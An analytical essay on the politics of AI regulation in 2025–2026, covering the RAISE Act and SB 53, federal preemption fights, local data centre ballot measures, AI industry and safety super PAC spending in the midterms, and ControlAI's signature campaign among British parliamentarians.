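| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it | Write a safety plan, report incidents, release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | $10 million, $30 million for repeat offences | Rewritten |
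| RAISE Act, as Hochul agreed to it | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeat offences | Law, 2025 |

Public interest in AI had hardly grown between SB 1047 and SB 53. Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, respondents to the Seismic Foundation's survey still ranked AI below most other problems. The main changes were that the new bill required less and faced weaker opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other companies fought it less hard. So in these two states, opposition seems to have determined how strict a law could be, while low public interest didn't prevent one from passing.

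Fear of losing the industry explains the pattern almost as well as lobbying does. The rewritten bills lost the clause that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, but kept the ones that require companies to write reports. A governor afraid of driving AI companies out of the state would have cut the same clause as one giving in to lobbyists.

### Congress and the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than a thousand pages by a single vote. One section would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the section was there and would have voted no if she had.

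Over the next few weeks, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban, along with child safety groups and country musicians. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Technology companies and investors still wanted the ban as much as they had in May, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the responsible committee, was their ally. The difference was that more people knew about it. This is the best evidence in American AI politics that public attention can defeat organised business.

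But the attention came mostly from people who already held office or ran organisations. Few voters could have named the provision, and the governors were defending their own powers as well as their citizens. Campaigners might therefore get results by alerting a few hundred influential people, without first making AI a priority for millions. The margin also exaggerates how much senators disliked the ban. A compromise between Cruz and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn had collapsed the day before, and once the ban's supporters knew they would lose, nearly all of them, including Cruz, voted with the majority.

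Republican leaders tried again that autumn by attaching a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but dropped it after further objections. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later anyway. In 2026, according to the campaign group Demand Progress, Trump and congressional leaders were again pushing for a law to stop states enforcing their AI rules.

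Federal safety legislation has done no better. In June 2026, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported bipartisan agreement that Congress should set more rules for AI, yet every effort to advance a law had stalled. Trump's hostility partly explains this, since the states acted and the federal government didn't. But he also failed to get Congress to override the states, even though his own party controlled it. Opponents on either side have many chances to stop a law in Congress, and they don't have to agree on an alternative. This fits Leicht's view that public attention is more useful for blocking laws than for passing them.

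### Data centres

Data centres allow a comparison within AI because they are large, loud and easy to find on a map, whereas a dangerous model looks like any other software. Feiner's *AI backlash is coming for elections* cites figures from the tracking group Data Center Watch showing that opponents had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion by spring 2026. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects, 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats. The $64 billion probably overstates what opponents achieved, because a company can still build a delayed project.

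*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions in all but one of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centres outright. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

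Several of the Ohio measures to restrict data centres won more than 70% of the vote, according to an organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A group linked to Leading the Future, the AI industry's biggest network of super PACs, spent heavily in the state. Attention was high, and the restrictions passed despite wealthy opposition, which suggests that organised money does not always decide AI policy.

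Data centre opponents won binding restrictions faster than campaigners for frontier safety. A village can ban a type of building with one vote, whereas SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from building anything and was signed nineteen months after SB 1047 was introduced.

Salience is only part of the reason. Residents decide local ballots themselves, so a company can't save its project by persuading one governor. Local measures are also easy to write, because anyone can check whether a building uses 25 megawatts, whereas experts disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous. A company that loses in Granville, Ohio, can look for land in another county, so it has less reason to fight each local vote than a national limit on training.

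Data centre opponents have won less at the state and federal levels. In October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, but the restrictions that passed in Ohio were local. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses in construction, and that Texas's next governor asked her predecessor for one. These are promises so far. The federal moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has little prospect of passing, even though data centres are the part of AI that voters care about most. If a visible and unpopular industry can avoid federal limits, salience alone is unlikely to produce them for frontier AI.

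### What the super PACs talked about

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The non-profit behind Public First has received $40 million from Anthropic, though Anthropic has stipulated that its money can't go towards elections.

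Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the networks' ads often didn't mention AI at all. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in Texas had received more than $2.8 million in total from AI-linked super PACs with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC.

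The AI industry has an obvious reason to campaign on other subjects, because its product is unpopular. The safety side often did the same, which is more surprising because most voters agree with that side. Public First's ads also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. If its strategists had thought AI safety would move votes in those races, they would presumably have mentioned it. NBC News notes that groups in other fields also campaign on subjects unrelated to their real aims, so the tactic isn't unique to AI. Still, it shows how experienced political professionals rated the issue when they had millions of dollars to spend.

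Keeping AI out of the ads also helps the industry, which does best when voters pay little attention to an issue, a condition Culpepper calls quiet politics. A candidate can accept the help, win by campaigning on immigration or health care, and enter Congress indebted to AI companies without voters having considered AI.

### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) puts the combined figure at $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

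Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assembly member (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). The groups supporting Bores outspent those attacking him by almost two to one, and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about AI could have picked either man. The result is therefore weak evidence that the industry defeated Bores for regulating it, though other legislators may well draw that lesson.

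The attack ads weren't about AI safety either. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* describes one that criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company whose software immigration authorities use. The ad's funders included some of the technology investors who might be expected to defend such a company. The race therefore shows that AI companies will spend millions to punish a legislator, but it provides very little evidence about whether voters object to AI regulation.

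### What the November results show

In July, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost. But a super PAC can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes crypto groups doing this in 2026. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

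Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how much the public disliked AI. The networks may also have decided that a safe seat was a better investment, since its holder will vote on AI bills for years.

Candidates backed by AI money mostly lost in close races. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (White's tracker gives nearly $4.1 million). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists other defeats, including those of Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Iowa and Kansas whom a conservative AI group had supported.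 In Kansas the group did mention AI, warning that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit.

These results are weak evidence of a backlash against AI money, because Republicans in general did badly that night. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those supported by the safety side, which wants more regulation. The safety side helped to unseat one Republican, Gabe Evans of Colorado, but a Republican it backed in an Alabama primary lost.

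Candidates' advertising is better evidence that AI has gained salience. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid ads about the power of technology companies, but only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026) reports an analysis that found more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centres. Campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so many must have believed this one worked.

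Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has reason to make the trend look decisive. It cites estimates that about $60 million was spent on such ads. Koltai reports more than $11 billion in total political advertising, so these ads made up roughly 0.5% of it. The share would be somewhat higher in the kinds of races Tech Oversight counted, because the $11 billion also covers other contests.

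Most of the ads connected Big Tech and data centres with the cost of living or with corruption in Washington, and only some warned of AI's dangers. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that both parties made much the same case against tax breaks and high electricity bills. By August, the Republican side had spent over $22 million on ads mentioning data centres and the Democratic side over $21 million. A voter who disliked data centres therefore often had no reason to prefer one candidate to the other.

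Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio, made data centres a central part of his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. That anger may have helped in places like Ohio, but Democrats also won where other subjects dominated, and Ruddock says one issue rarely decides a statewide campaign. In July, Axios had found no candidates clearly winning or losing on AI alone (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

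Voters in the election never had a clear choice for or against limits on frontier AI. The election showed that politicians will take up AI when it affects electricity bills, which supports the view that public attention changes their behaviour. It can't show whether they would oppose the industry over a danger that hasn't yet harmed their voters.

### British lawmakers without public pressure

ControlAI's work in Britain tests whether politicians will act on extinction risk when few voters are asking them to. The most detailed account is an assessment by lgonza and other members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff who briefed politicians. By 5 May 2026, it had 125 signatures on a statement, 93 from members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons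 and the Lords, and 32 from members of the devolved legislatures. Just under half of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign.

Public pressure seems to have contributed little. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. This is good evidence for ControlAI's belief that a frank conversation can win a politician's support before the issue is salient, at least among politicians willing to meet.

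The statement they signed calls for less than ControlAI wants. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so signatories endorse a report of what others have said without themselves claiming that AI might kill everyone. They do assert that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence, and an MP from the governing party can sign it without disagreeing with her leaders.

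Two House of Lords debates and a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill followed. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with its input and tabled it on 18 March 2026, with eleven MPs from three parties as co-sponsors. It would give ministers new powers to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May, and neither ControlAI nor the Torchbearer assessment names any law resulting from the campaign. About 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed the statement, so the amendment would need many more supporters or the government's backing to pass.

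The Torchbearer assessment counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers meet AI companies for many reasons, such as investment and public services, so the figure doesn't measure lobbying against regulation. It still suggests that ControlAI has been winning over people with little say in what the government proposes, while the industry has been speaking to the ministers who decide it.

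None of this evidence is independent. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft, and some of its staff founded Torchbearer Community. The paper declares the conflict of interest and invites criticism, but it also recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. Its main measure is how fast ControlAI gathered signatures compared with eight other British campaigns, and ControlAI does very well on it. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year.

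The comparison changes if the aim is legislation. The clearest success among the eight was the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth started in 2005 to campaign for a climate law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. More than 100 organisations also backed the campaign, and most MPs already accepted its cause, so the letters may not have been decisive. But MPs who voted for the act knew that many of their constituents wanted it, while those who signed ControlAI's statement could not have assumed similar support.
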